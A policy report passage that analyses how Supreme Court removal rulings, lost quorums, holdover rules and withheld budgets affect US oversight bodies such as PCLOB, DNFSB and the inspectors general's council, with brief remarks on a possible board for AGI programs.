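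An oversight board probably can't use this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes *Cook* as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officers at will. The report suggests that the justices might look for founding-era counterparts when they judge other agencies. The best candidate for an oversight board is the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims against the government. James Madison argued in 1789 that there might be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the president's pleasure, and Sotomayor relied on that remark. Roberts answered that Madison's proposal would have let the president remove the comptroller, so this comparison looks unlikely to help a board.

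*Cook* is more useful for the protections it adds to a valid for-cause clause. The Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that only the president can judge what counts as cause. A court may ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether it shows "unfitness for the place" or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. The president must also tell the official the charges and allow a reply before deciding. A court may also keep the official in office during the lawsuit, which would have made a big difference to LeBlanc and Felten.

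Other boards might get a weaker version of this protection. Roberts tied the high threshold for cause to the Federal Reserve's special history, but the right to notice and a reply rests on an older, more general rule about officials with fixed terms. Cook had also never left her post, and the legal treatise Roberts relied on describes courts protecting officials who are still in office. A government that first cuts off a member's email and building access, as happened at PCLOB, could argue that the member is no longer in office and therefore not protected.

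### What the justices left open

Roberts wrote that the FTC's work falls so clearly within executive power that he did not need to define where that power ends. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the *Slaughter* opinion except the part that leaves this question open.

The most important one concerns offices that carry no executive power. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, and nobody thinks they wield the president's authority. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision on the Federal Election Commission. In that case, the Court distinguished the power to sue, which is executive, from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may be "merely in aid of the legislative function of Congress." Most of an oversight board's work is investigative and informative.

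The Supreme Court also held that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions," but "may not foist those agencies upon the President" and so deprive the president of executive power. Courts could read this in two ways, and PCLOB's and DNFSB's chances depend heavily on which reading a court adopts.

Under one reading, the rule depends on what the body does. Roberts objected to foisting agencies on the president because it takes away executive power. A board that only investigates and reports takes none away, so it should not matter that it sits in the executive branch. Under the other reading, the rule depends on where the body sits. Congress can have independent help in its own branch, but anyone who works in the president's branch answers to the president. Roberts ended this part of the opinion by saying that everyone within the president's "general administrative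 control" must be removable at will, which fits the second reading better. But he also preserved the idea that an agency without executive power need not fall under the rule, and that idea would have little effect if location alone decided the question. The reading based on function therefore seems somewhat more likely to prevail.

The justices also made an exception for courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, which they did not rule on because nobody had argued about them in the case. Sotomayor found this exception hard to reconcile with the majority's logic, since Roberts treats judging cases as an executive task when agencies do it. The exception could matter for a body that hears disputes about access or clearances, but not for one that writes reports.

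The last gap concerns inferior officers, meaning those with a superior below the president. The Court upheld protection from dismissal for some of them in 1886 and again in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), and the *Slaughter* majority did not say whether those holdings survive. Sotomayor doubted that they would, because a protected officer of any rank breaks the chain of command that Roberts described. The government's lawyer had conceded at argument that the logic extends to inferior officers. This matters for any plan to give oversight to an official appointed by a department head rather than to a board appointed by the president.

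A board defending its for-cause clause would need five votes. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would presumably side with it, since they think Congress may protect even the FTC. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the most likely to join them, because they have already made an exception for the Federal Reserve. That makes the question closer than the 6–3 vote suggests, though both men may regard the Federal Reserve as unique.

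### Four bodies, from advice to licensing

PCLOB has the best chance of keeping a written for-cause clause. In *Slaughter*, Roberts defined executive power mainly by the actions an agency takes toward private parties, and PCLOB takes none because it only reviews, advises and reports. He also objected that agencies shielded from the president tend to become more responsive to Congress, but that objection fits poorly with a board whose job includes informing Congress.

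The Supreme Court even supplied an argument for such boards. Roberts quoted Hamilton, who wrote that the people need the opportunity of "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust." Hamilton thought having a single president would make this easier, but voters also need a watchdog's reports to discover misconduct in a classified program.

The clause would probably stand, though the best argument against it is that PCLOB also advises the president. Hamilton objected to putting a president under the "control and co-operation of others, in the capacity of counselors." Roberts also quoted that passage, along with a question from President Ulysses Grant: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" A president could object that PCLOB's members are such counselors, with a right to see the government's most sensitive files. But PCLOB's members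 can only criticize a president's decisions, whereas the counselors Hamilton had in mind could obstruct them. Congress could improve the clause's chances by having the board report to Congress alone. The D.C. Circuit may give an early indication in LeBlanc's pending appeal, unless it decides that case on the statute's silence.

The odds for DNFSB are closer to even. In its favor, the energy secretary may reject any recommendation, so the decision stays with an officer whom the president can dismiss. The board demands reports from a government department, as Congress routinely does. A court could reasonably see DNFSB as a group of experts whose advice the secretary must answer but need not follow.

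Several features of DNFSB count against protecting it. It works much closer to the operation of a program than PCLOB does, and it addresses its recommendations to the secretary rather than to Congress, which makes it harder to describe as an aid to lawmakers. Its reporting requirements bind a member of the cabinet, and any subpoena it sends to a contractor at a weapons site is a legal command to a private party. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies that *Slaughter* is likely to turn into purely executive ones. Dissenters have a reason to describe a ruling's effects broadly, but the Chemical Safety Board's resemblance to DNFSB is still a concern.

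Congress would risk little by writing the clause anyway. Roberts noted that when the Court finds a removal clause invalid, its practice is to cut out the clause and keep the rest of the statute, so the board would survive and its members would be no worse off than they are now. Sotomayor suggested that if the FTC had gained too much power, the Court could strike down the added powers instead of the removal protection. Congress could write that idea into a statute for DNFSB, for example by ending the board's subpoena power if a court found it incompatible with the for-cause clause. It is uncertain whether judges would follow such an instruction, but they would at least know which of the two Congress valued more.

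A clause allowing inspectors general to be removed only for cause would probably be struck down, at least for those the president appoints. Their best argument for protection is that they investigate the government and can recommend changes but not order them. They could also cite *Morrison*, in which the Court upheld removal protection for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials. Inspectors general have less power than that counsel, so arguably they can be protected too. They may also count as inferior officers, because they work under the general supervision of a department's head.

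But this supervision also places inspectors general in the president's chain of command. They can also subpoena private contractors. Roberts called investigative power "quintessentially executive" when he criticized *Humphrey's*, although he later cited *Buckley* for the possibility that investigation can aid Congress. The two passages are consistent if investigating to enforce the law is executive and investigating to inform Congress is not. Inspectors general do both, since their findings can lead to action against a contractor as well as to a report.

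The existing rule on notice and reasons is safer because it leaves the choice to the president, but it is not entirely safe. Slaughter's lawyers argued that Congress may reasonably limit dismissals to "certain causes" and require "certain processes." Roberts replied that this principle was "neither limiting nor much of a principle." The government could now cite that reply against the notice rule, whose constitutionality Judge Reyes left undecided.

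The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a for-cause clause but almost certainly can't keep it. The commission licenses the construction and operation of civilian reactors, and it writes and enforces their safety rules. The FTC lost its clause because it held these kinds of power. The commission's defenders could argue that a licensing hearing resembles a court case, or that nuclear safety needs expert judgment free of political pressure. Sotomayor put the management of nuclear energy first in her list of functions that Congress and presidents had kept at a distance from politics. But the majority accepted neither kind of argument for the FTC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no counterpart from the 1790s that could qualify it for the Federal Reserve's exception.

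The commission keeps all its legal powers, including the power to refuse a license. But if a commissioner votes against one that the White House wants, the president can fire that commissioner the same day. The same would be true of an agency that licensed advanced AI models.

The more power an oversight body has to give orders, the less Congress can protect its members from removal. A board that could halt a training run in an AGI program would be exercising executive power on almost any definition, so the president could remove its members at will. Congress might be able to protect the members of a board that could only inspect and report, but someone else would have to act on its findings.

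Until recently, custom made the trade-off less severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, observed that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission had generally been independent despite having no for-cause clause. Since the dismissals of 2025, no board can count on that custom.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the tools that remain:

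- Congress can require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm members.
- It can require supermajority votes. The president's party usually holds a bare majority of seats, so an agency would then need at least one vote from the other side.
- It can prescribe procedures that agencies must follow, such as those for making rules or collecting information. The Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules of this kind.
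- The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can require confirmation for lower-ranking officers as well.
- Congress can take back powers it has delegated, divide them among other agencies, or abolish an agency altogether.

The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and voting rules can keep an agency from acting quickly, or from acting at all. That risk can be acceptable for a regulator, because a president who wants to use its powers has to win over other people first. For a watchdog, the same rules favor a president who dislikes its reports and is happy for it to do nothing. At PCLOB, three dismissals left the board without the quorum it needed to take formal action. A supermajority rule could be just as harmful. If a five-member board needed four votes to publish, two members from the president's party could block any critical report.

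Procedural rules suit a watchdog better, especially when they bind the agency under review. The energy secretary must answer DNFSB in writing by a deadline, whether or not the president can dismiss the board's members. Congress could impose a similar duty on the head of an AGI program. But the rules the Supreme Court has tolerated so far apply to agencies generally, and a president might challenge one written for a single secret program.

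Taking powers back is the hardest of these options. Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill to do so, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to recover powers it had given away by a simple majority. Congress therefore has a strong reason to settle the terms of oversight in the law that first authorizes or funds an AGI program, when the president still needs that authorization or funding.

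## How a board loses its quorum and what it can do without one

An oversight board can lose its quorum without the president dismissing anyone. If nobody replaces the members whose terms have ended, the board eventually falls below the three it needs. Before January 2025, PCLOB and DNFSB had each lost their quorum at least once without any dismissals.

### The arithmetic of empty seats

DNFSB shows most clearly how a board loses its quorum, because its terms end at regular intervals. Under the U.S. Code, the first five members received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, and all later terms last five years, so one term ends each year.

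Suppose every empty seat takes the same amount of time to fill. One seat comes open each year, so the average number of empty seats equals that time in years. If filling a seat takes two years, two seats are always empty and the board has exactly the three members it needs for a quorum. If it takes any longer, a third seat comes open before the first is filled, and the board lacks a quorum for part of every year.

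If every member stays for one extra year under a holdover rule, each vacancy is a year shorter, and the board can tolerate a delay of three years instead of two.

| Delay in replacing each member | Empty seats without a holdover | Empty seats with a one-year holdover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 2 years | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 years | 2 or 3: no quorum half the time | 1 or 2 |
| 3 years | 3: never a quorum | 2 |
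| 4 years | 4: never a quorum | 3: never a quorum |

If confirmations stop, a full board falls to four members when the first term ends, three when the second ends, and two when the third ends. The fall to two members takes between two and three years, depending on how soon the first term ends, so a president who appoints nobody can take a full board below its quorum within a single four-year term. A holdover year would postpone the loss to between three and four years, so the board might barely keep its quorum until the president's term ends.

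Early resignations increase the number of empty seats, which depends on how many members leave each year and how long each seat takes to fill. If one term expires each year and one member also resigns early every two years, about 1.5 seats open up a year. The board then averages two empty seats if each takes about 16 months to fill, rather than two years. Departures also tend to cluster, so a board can lose its quorum even if it has enough members on average.

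DNFSB has been close to the quorum threshold for years. At its lowest point in each year from 2015 to 2025, it had an average of about 1.8 empty seats, based on GAO's counts. The board last had five members in 2017, and its lowest membership in each year from 2019 to 2022 was exactly three. Thomas Summers, acting chair for most of 2025, said his own appointment and that of his colleague Patricia Lee each took about two years from the White House's first contact to Senate confirmation, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB formally cites departure of Acting Chair Summers* (2025).

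A delay in filling a DNFSB seat also shortens the successor's service, because each term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty. The Senate first confirmed Summers for only the last two months of someone else's term. It confirmed Lee about 21 months into a five-year term, and Lee may not serve a second, because the statute allows one only to members confirmed more than two years into their first.

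PCLOB's terms last six years, which slows turnover a little. Since December 2022, each term has started on the date of appointment, so a member who arrives late still gets the full six years. But this change removed the fixed spacing between terms. If the Senate confirms three members on the same day, all three terms may end together six years later.

### The record of both boards

| Board | Period without a quorum | Fewest members | What caused it |
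|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | January 2008 to August 2012 | 0 | Nobody took office at the new agency |
| PCLOB | January 2017 to October 2018 | 1 | Resignations and expired terms |
| PCLOB | July 2021 to February 2022 | 2 | Three departures in seven months |
| PCLOB | From January 2025, except for 41 days that year | 1 | Dismissals |
| DNFSB | October 2023 to July 2024 | 2 | A resignation |
| DNFSB | From January 2025 | 1 | The chair's departure, then an expired term |

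PCLOB lacked a quorum for about eight of the 18 years between January 2008 and April 2026, judging by the dates of service in PCLOB's *Board Members* and later press reports. The 2025 dismissals account for just over one of those years. The longest gap followed the 2007 reform that made PCLOB independent. The old board's last members left in January 2008, and the first new ones took office in August 2012. The Intercept blamed this gap on a lack of cooperation between the parties under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

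The next gap began when David Medine resigned as chair in July 2016. He had no successor for more than two years. The board lost its quorum when Patricia Wald and James Dempsey left in January 2017, and Rachel Brand left in February. Elisebeth Collins was then the only member until October 2018, when three others joined. The staff were preparing for the gap by early December 2016, according to emails that The Intercept obtained. Before losing its quorum, the board completed a classified report on the CIA and an assessment of a presidential directive on privacy. It did not finish a public report on Executive Order 12333, a Reagan-era order on surveillance, which it had planned for the end of 2016. Members whose terms are ending know the date in advance, but the members dismissed in 2025 had two days' notice.

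The board lost three members between January and July 2021. Only Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc remained until Sharon Bradford Franklin and Beth Williams joined in February 2022.

PCLOB would probably have lost its quorum again in January 2026 even without the dismissals of January 2025. One seat had been empty since December 2023, and Franklin had to leave on January 29, 2025 in any case. That would have left Felten, LeBlanc and Williams, the three members needed for a quorum. Felten's holdover year would have ended on January 29, 2026, so the board would have needed a new member by then to keep its quorum.

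Williams's own term ended on the same day in 2026, but she stayed on. PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that she addressed National Security Agency staff as a board member the next day. In April, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) still described her as the only member. The law lets her stay until January 29, 2027 at the latest. Unless the president and the Senate reappoint her or add someone else by then, PCLOB will have no members.

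The DNFSB had never lost its quorum before October 2023, when one of its three members resigned. Lee's confirmation restored the quorum in July 2024, but the board lost it again in early 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, left and two members remained. Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025, leaving Lee as the only member. Lee's term runs until October 18, 2027.

President Trump had nominated nobody to DNFSB by late October 2025, although Summers understood that the administration was vetting two people. The board had also sent the White House a list of possible nominees, according to Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The board still had one member in August 2026, according to a campaign text in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). If the two candidates take as long to join the board as Summers and Lee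 did, they will arrive at about the time Lee's term ends. If both arrive before then, the board will have three members and Lee will be able to stay after the term ends. If only one does, Lee will have to leave and the board will again have one member.

### Two holdover rules

That difference comes from DNFSB's unusual holdover rule. Until 2020, a member whose term had ended could stay until a successor took office. Congress passed a law in December 2019, effective a year later, that requires members to leave when their terms end unless their departure would leave the board without a quorum.

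DNFSB officials told GAO that Congress set the limit to ensure turnover among members who were not working cooperatively. Outside reviews in 2018 had found that the members' hostile relations with one another were damaging the whole agency, and one of the reviews recommended refreshing the membership. All the members from that time have since left.

But the rule doesn't help a board that has already lost its quorum. A member may stay as long as necessary if leaving would reduce the board from three members to two, but not if the board has only two already. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch*, Summers could have stayed to preserve a quorum, but the board no longer had one. Under the old rule, he could have stayed until a successor arrived.

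The limit also stops the board from building up a reserve of members. If the board has four members and one's term ends, that member must leave, which leaves three, and one more departure breaks the quorum. DNFSB lost its quorum this way both times. The limit makes it harder to recover from the shortage of members but did not cause it, since the board had already fallen to three in 2019. Congress could have removed quarrelsome members with less harm to the board by limiting the holdover to a year or two instead of tying it to the quorum.

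PCLOB's rule has moved in the opposite direction. Before December 2022, members could stay after their term expired for only 60 days while Congress was in session unless the president had nominated a successor, and even then only until the Senate's session ended. A president could therefore shorten a holdover by nominating nobody. The U.S. Code now lets members choose to stay for up to a year. This is the better of the two designs because it works however many members the board has and does not depend on the president. Its weakness is that a year is short compared with how long appointments take.

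Neither rule prevents a member from leaving. The statute would have let Connery stay, because her departure broke DNFSB's quorum. An open-ended extension at a small agency may not appeal to an expert with other options.

### What PCLOB may do below its quorum

PCLOB's statute includes little about what the board may do without a quorum, so the board wrote its own rules. The current rules are in *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant*, a policy dated October 23, 2024, three months before the dismissals. The timing mattered because only a board with a quorum can change the policy.

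Without a quorum, individual members may still testify and advise the president, the agencies and Congress in their own names. The staff may continue projects that the board began while it had a quorum, and may request documents and conduct interviews for them. They may also brief Congress. They may publish a "Staff Report" only if all remaining members approve and the report states that no quorum voted on it. PCLOB published its April 2026 staff report on Section 702 surveillance while it lacked a quorum.

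The policy forbids issuing anything in the name of the board as a whole, including formal advice and board reports. In place of the half-yearly report, staff must send Congress a short statement that the board has no quorum. Congress therefore loses its regular record of the board's dissents and of the advice that agencies ignored.

A board without a quorum also has to rely more on agencies' willingness to share information. If an agency refuses a request, the policy bars staff from appealing to the agency's head, as a board with a quorum could, and leaves the board's general counsel to settle the dispute with counterparts at the agency. The board also cannot ask the Attorney General for a subpoena.

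The ban on new projects does more damage the longer it lasts. At first the staff have plenty of approved work, but they cannot open a review of a surveillance program that begins after the quorum is gone. The Intercept found the same ban in a list that PCLOB's staff drew up for congressional aides in 2017. A similar rule would probably hurt an AGI board sooner, because the program might replace the systems under review within months. The harm would depend on how broadly the board had defined its projects before it lost its quorum.

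When only one member remains, the requirement of unanimous approval lets that person veto any staff report, and the member can also restrict the staff's other work. A board has five members partly so that no single person decides what the public learns, and the policy cannot preserve that protection when only one is left. A member with strong views could approve only the reports that support those views, with no colleague to dissent.

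If the last member leaves, the staff may not issue any advice or oversight reports. An acting director, whom the departing member chooses from the staff, can supervise employees and sign contracts under $500,000, but may not act as head of the agency in its oversight work. According to the policy, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents fill many posts temporarily, does not apply to PCLOB, so the president cannot use it to install temporary members. This protects the board from hand-picked substitutes, but it also rules out a quick way to restore the quorum.

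Williams has been more optimistic about the board's position. In a February 2025 speech reported in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, she said that PCLOB was "open for business." She pointed out that staff had produced recommendations on CIA activity during the 2021–2022 gap. That is a fair point about the staff's abilities, but that gap lasted seven months, and two existing members were still on the board to supervise the work.

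### What DNFSB may do below its quorum

Congress has given DNFSB more help to work without a quorum. Since December 2022, its chair has been able to exercise the board's powers for up to a year after the quorum is lost, in consultation with another member. The chair must notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days. After another 30 days, the chair may issue recommendations to the energy secretary and begin investigations, if another member agrees and the committees are told of each one within 30 days.

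This emergency power seems to work. DNFSB issued its recommendation on transporting radioactive material at Los Alamos on January 26, 2024, three months after losing its quorum, so it presumably relied on this provision. The secretary accepted the recommendation in May and sent a plan for carrying it out in October, according to GAO.

However, the board needs at least two members to issue recommendations. Summers and Lee could do so together from early 2025, but the board lost this power when Summers left on October 18, leaving Lee as the only member.

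The Government Accountability Office reported that after a year without a quorum, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice. The board's formal recommendations were never binding either, but the energy secretary had to answer them. The secretary has no such duty with informal advice and can ignore it without telling anyone.

Whether the board can still hold hearings is less clear. Officials told GAO that it could not, but under the statute three members form a quorum and "a lesser number may hold hearings." On the plain wording, Lee could probably hold a hearing alone, although one could argue that a single person is not a "number" of members in the intended sense. A public hearing could draw attention to a problem without a formal recommendation.

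Before leaving, Summers delegated some of DNFSB's authority to senior staff, including the authority to impose reporting requirements on the Energy Department. These requirements may matter more day to day than recommendations do. The board had no quorum for most of fiscal year 2024, but it still sent the department 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues that year, and ten of the letters required a response.

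The delegation may well have ended with the emergency year. The chair could use the board's powers without a quorum only during that year, and probably could not delegate them for any longer. The statute expressly lets the chair delegate administrative functions, such as managing staff and spending, but that clause does not mention reporting requirements. A department could make this argument to avoid answering a staff letter.

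The technical staff and resident inspectors can continue their work in any case. Energy Department officials told GAO that the number of board members does not affect their day-to-day dealings with DNFSB. A board member and DNFSB officials worried that the department would take the agency's letters less seriously without a full board of experts behind them. Both may be right, since routine contact can continue even if the staff can no longer press a point that the department resists.

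### Neglect, Senate delay or intent

A vacancy alone doesn't show whether the White House forgot to fill the seat, the Senate was slow to confirm a nominee, or the president wanted the seat empty. The evidence suggests that all three have contributed, to different degrees at each board.

Lee's appointment shows how delays in nomination and confirmation add up. The seat's new term began in October 2022. President Biden formally nominated Lee in July 2023, five months after announcing that he would, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*. The Senate confirmed Lee 12 months later, and Lee arrived in September 2024. The White House was responsible for about nine months of the delay and the Senate for a year, but there is no sign that either wanted to weaken the board.

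The Senate's clearest failure was its handling of William White, a former DNFSB staff member and senior Energy Department official whom Biden nominated in May 2024. The full Senate never took up the nomination, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 06*. If it had confirmed White that year, the board would still have had three members after Connery left. Summers could then have stayed past October 2025, because leaving would have cost the board its quorum. DNFSB could have kept working as long as all three members were willing to stay and the president did not dismiss them.

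Neglect best explains why PCLOB lacked a quorum after 2017. Trump said in February 2017 that hundreds of unfilled government posts were "unnecessary to have," but he was talking about the administration in general. He later nominated members from both parties, and all five seats were full by 2019, which would be unlikely if he had been determined to disable the board.

Evidence of the administration's support for DNFSB since 2025 is mixed. Summers told Exchange Monitor, in *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*, that there were "strong indications that the administration supports the board." Summers was also open to a job in that administration, which is a reason to discount the praise. The White House's backing for a budget increase of about 7%, while it cut many other agencies, is better evidence. Still, a board with a well-funded staff but no quorum might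 suit an administration that values technical advice but does not want to answer formal recommendations.

By September 2025, board members and officials had told both the White House and Congress about the risks of the empty seats. If the White House and Congress are neglecting the vacancies, they are doing so knowing the consequences.

The case for intent is strongest at PCLOB, where the White House created the vacancies by dismissing three members. Under the party limit, a full board needs at least two people from outside the president's party, but a quorum does not need any. Trump could therefore have restored the quorum by nominating two Republicans to join Williams, and his party controlled the Senate, so disagreement between the parties does not explain why the board still had no quorum in April 2026. The White House may have left it that way for more than a year because it had other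 priorities, but it had chosen to break the quorum.

DNFSB is the only board where Congress has tried to make presidents explain vacancies. The president has 180 days to nominate someone or report to the Senate, and for Summers's seat that deadline fell on April 16, 2026. PCLOB's statute has no such deadline, so a president can leave its seats empty without giving a reason.

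## How budgets and staff are withheld

When a board's seats are empty, its staff do nearly all of its remaining work, so their budget matters even more. The money goes through five steps each year. The board sends a request to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can change it before putting it in the president's budget. Congress then decides how much to appropriate, OMB releases that money in portions (apportionment), and the board spends it. The money can be cut or delayed at every step, but some cuts are much easier to see than others.

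| Step | Who can reduce the money | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request to OMB | The board itself, by asking for too little | Usually nothing, although an inspector general's own estimate appears in the president's budget |
| President's budget | OMB | The final figure, but seldom what the board first asked for |
| Appropriation | Congress | The full amount, in a public law |
| Apportionment | OMB | The amounts released and deferred, which OMB publishes |
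| Spending | The board, or OMB by telling it to save | Yearly financial reports, after the fact |

### PCLOB: money that came too late to spend

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost the use of much of its money in fiscal 2024, although Congress eventually gave it almost all of the $14.4 million it had requested. Congress passed appropriations late, and the Office of Management and Budget told the board to make drastic cuts in case it received as much as 19% less, according to the board's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The board delayed hiring and computer upgrades, limited travel and training, and cut contracts.

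In April 2024, halfway through the fiscal year, Congress appropriated $13.7 million, only 5% less than the request. The board could not catch up on everything in the six months left, and about $3.4 million, a quarter of the appropriation, went unused that year. OMB's forecast did more damage than the actual cut. This happened under President Biden, and there is no sign that OMB was trying to weaken the board.

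PCLOB kept the $3.4 million because its appropriations last two years. In fiscal 2025 the board had $17.9 million available, including another $13.7 million from Congress, and paid out $13.1 million, up from $11.6 million the year before. Its costs rose mostly because of staff it had hired in late fiscal 2024 and early fiscal 2025. It ended the year with fewer than 30 full-time employees.

PCLOB had funding when the White House dismissed three of its members. Since then, the lack of a quorum has limited its work more than its budget has.

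The board's appropriation was much larger in fiscal 2016, at $21.3 million, but that included money for a move to a new headquarters with a secure facility for classified material. The move cost far less than planned, and the board eventually returned millions of dollars to the Treasury. The later decline is therefore not evidence that the board was underfunded.

### DNFSB: a flat budget beside a growing program

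DNFSB's budget has hardly changed while the program it oversees has grown quickly. The White House requested $45 million for the board for fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB*. The White House requested $45 million again for fiscal 2027, and in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill with $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB would again receive $42 million under House Apps bill* (2026).

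Most of the sites DNFSB watches belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The table compares the board's funding with NNSA's budget for weapons activities, using figures from NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Fiscal year | DNFSB | Weapons activities | DNFSB's money per $1,000 of weapons activities |
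|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $42.6 million spent | $19.3 billion | $2.21 |
| 2026 | $42 million appropriated | $20.4 billion, plus $3.9 billion outside the regular appropriation | $1.73 |
| 2027 | $45 million requested, $42 million in the House bill | $27.4 billion requested | $1.64, or $1.53 under the House bill |

If Congress approves the weapons request and holds the board at $42 million, this ratio will have fallen by almost a third in two years. The ratio is a rough measure because the board also watches nuclear cleanup sites, which have a separate budget. Much of the new weapons money may also go to construction, and a building that costs twice as much does not need twice as many safety engineers. But construction does add to the board's work, since its duties include reviewing the design and construction of new facilities. The government plans to make at least 80 plutonium pits, the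 cores of nuclear weapons, each year. Workers at the sites have also sent the board more safety complaints since it set up a formal complaints program in fiscal 2023.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had 106 staff positions in fiscal 2025 and is requesting 120, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The request comes to about $263,000 per person in salary and benefits, so the $3 million that Congress left out for 2026 would have paid for about 11 people. The law caps the staff at 130, which limits how much more money would help. The cap will matter more if the weapons program keeps growing.

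DNFSB's funding has therefore stagnated, and Congress is more responsible than the White House. But the budget justification gives only the president's figure, so it doesn't show whether the board first asked OMB for more.

The White House has been less generous to the office that audits the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which is the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut that office's budget by 24%, to $14.2 million, of which only $1.3 million is for work on DNFSB.

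Small boards also depend on other agencies for basic services. The Interior Department handles DNFSB's personnel and financial management, and a Treasury bureau handles PCLOB's procurement. The General Services Administration, the government's landlord, once estimated that DNFSB would need $25.8 million to move when its lease expired in March 2026, more than half of the board's annual budget. DNFSB is looking for smaller, cheaper space, so the final bill may be much lower, but its 2027 request is based on rent staying the same. There is no sign that any of these agencies has used its position against a board, but an administration could disrupt a board through its payroll or lease without changing its appropriation.

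### The withholding from the inspectors general's council

In autumn 2025, OMB disrupted oversight through a shared service, though it is unclear whether that was its aim. The inspectors general have a joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008. The council trains auditors and investigators and reviews complaints against inspectors general. It also runs Oversight.gov, a library of more than 34,000 reports, and hosts the websites of 28 inspector general offices, including their legally required whistleblower hotlines, according to Defense One (2025).

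In late September 2025, OMB told the council that it would not apportion any money for the fiscal year beginning October 1. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reported that the council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told Congress OMB was doing this "despite funds currently being available." The money was in an account that never expires. Without it, the council expected to furlough 25 permanent employees and stop its legally required work, according to FEDmanager's *White House Moves to Defund Key Oversight Office; Websites Go Dark*.

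OMB gave different explanations in public and in private. Its spokesman said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan and had sometimes lied to the public. "The American people will no longer be funding this corruption," he added, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. But OMB staff had told the Senate that the decision to withhold the council's money might be part of a review of its activities. Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate's Appropriations and Judiciary Committees, replied in a letter that OMB could review the council while it kept working, and asked what legal authority OMB had for withholding the money.

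The council's own website, Oversight.gov and most of the sites it hosts went offline on October 1. The inspectors general of the Justice Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency lost their pages, according to POGO's *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight*. Visitors saw a message blaming "a lack of apportionment of funds." Reports of the number of sites affected range from at least 15 to all 28. A letter from two House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025), lists the inspectors general of the Energy Department and the NRC, both of which matter for nuclear safety, among the offices that rely on the council's systems. Many offices put up temporary sites, but the early ones lacked the offices' reports and gave whistleblowers fewer ways to send information confidentially.

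The government shutdown that began the same day was not the cause, since most of the council's money does not come from annual appropriations. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* lists a $22.5 million budget, of which only $1.85 million was to come directly from Congress. The rest was to come from charges on the 72 member offices and from tuition fees.

OMB backed down in stages. Within days of the senators' letter, it released $5 million for the council's committee on pandemic spending (Senate Judiciary Committee, *OMB Releases $5 Million for PRAC Following Push by Grassley, Collins*). The rest of the council waited until November 18, when OMB released $4.3 million of the $27.6 million in the council's account, enough to operate until January 30, 2026, and put off the other $23.3 million until fiscal 2027 (OMB, 2025). The council's website and Oversight.gov were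 back that afternoon, but several offices were still using temporary sites (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*, 2025).

A later apportionment added $3.1 million for the second quarter, according to OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*. That brought the total to $7.4 million, a quarter of the $29.5 million then in the account, and left $22.1 million deferred to fiscal 2027. Some of the deferral may be ordinary, because the fund carries money over from year to year. But $7.4 million is only about two-thirds of what the council's budget implied for half a year. The council also received some direct appropriations, but they could have closed only a small part of the gap.

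Congress may now abolish the council. In July 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would do so one year after enactment, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up*. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, proposed by the committee's chairman, Comer (2026), would have OMB set standards for inspections, mediate disputes between inspectors general and run Oversight.gov, which OMB previously took offline by withholding money. American Oversight, an advocacy group, opposes the bill because it would give the White House authority over inspectors general (*Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026).

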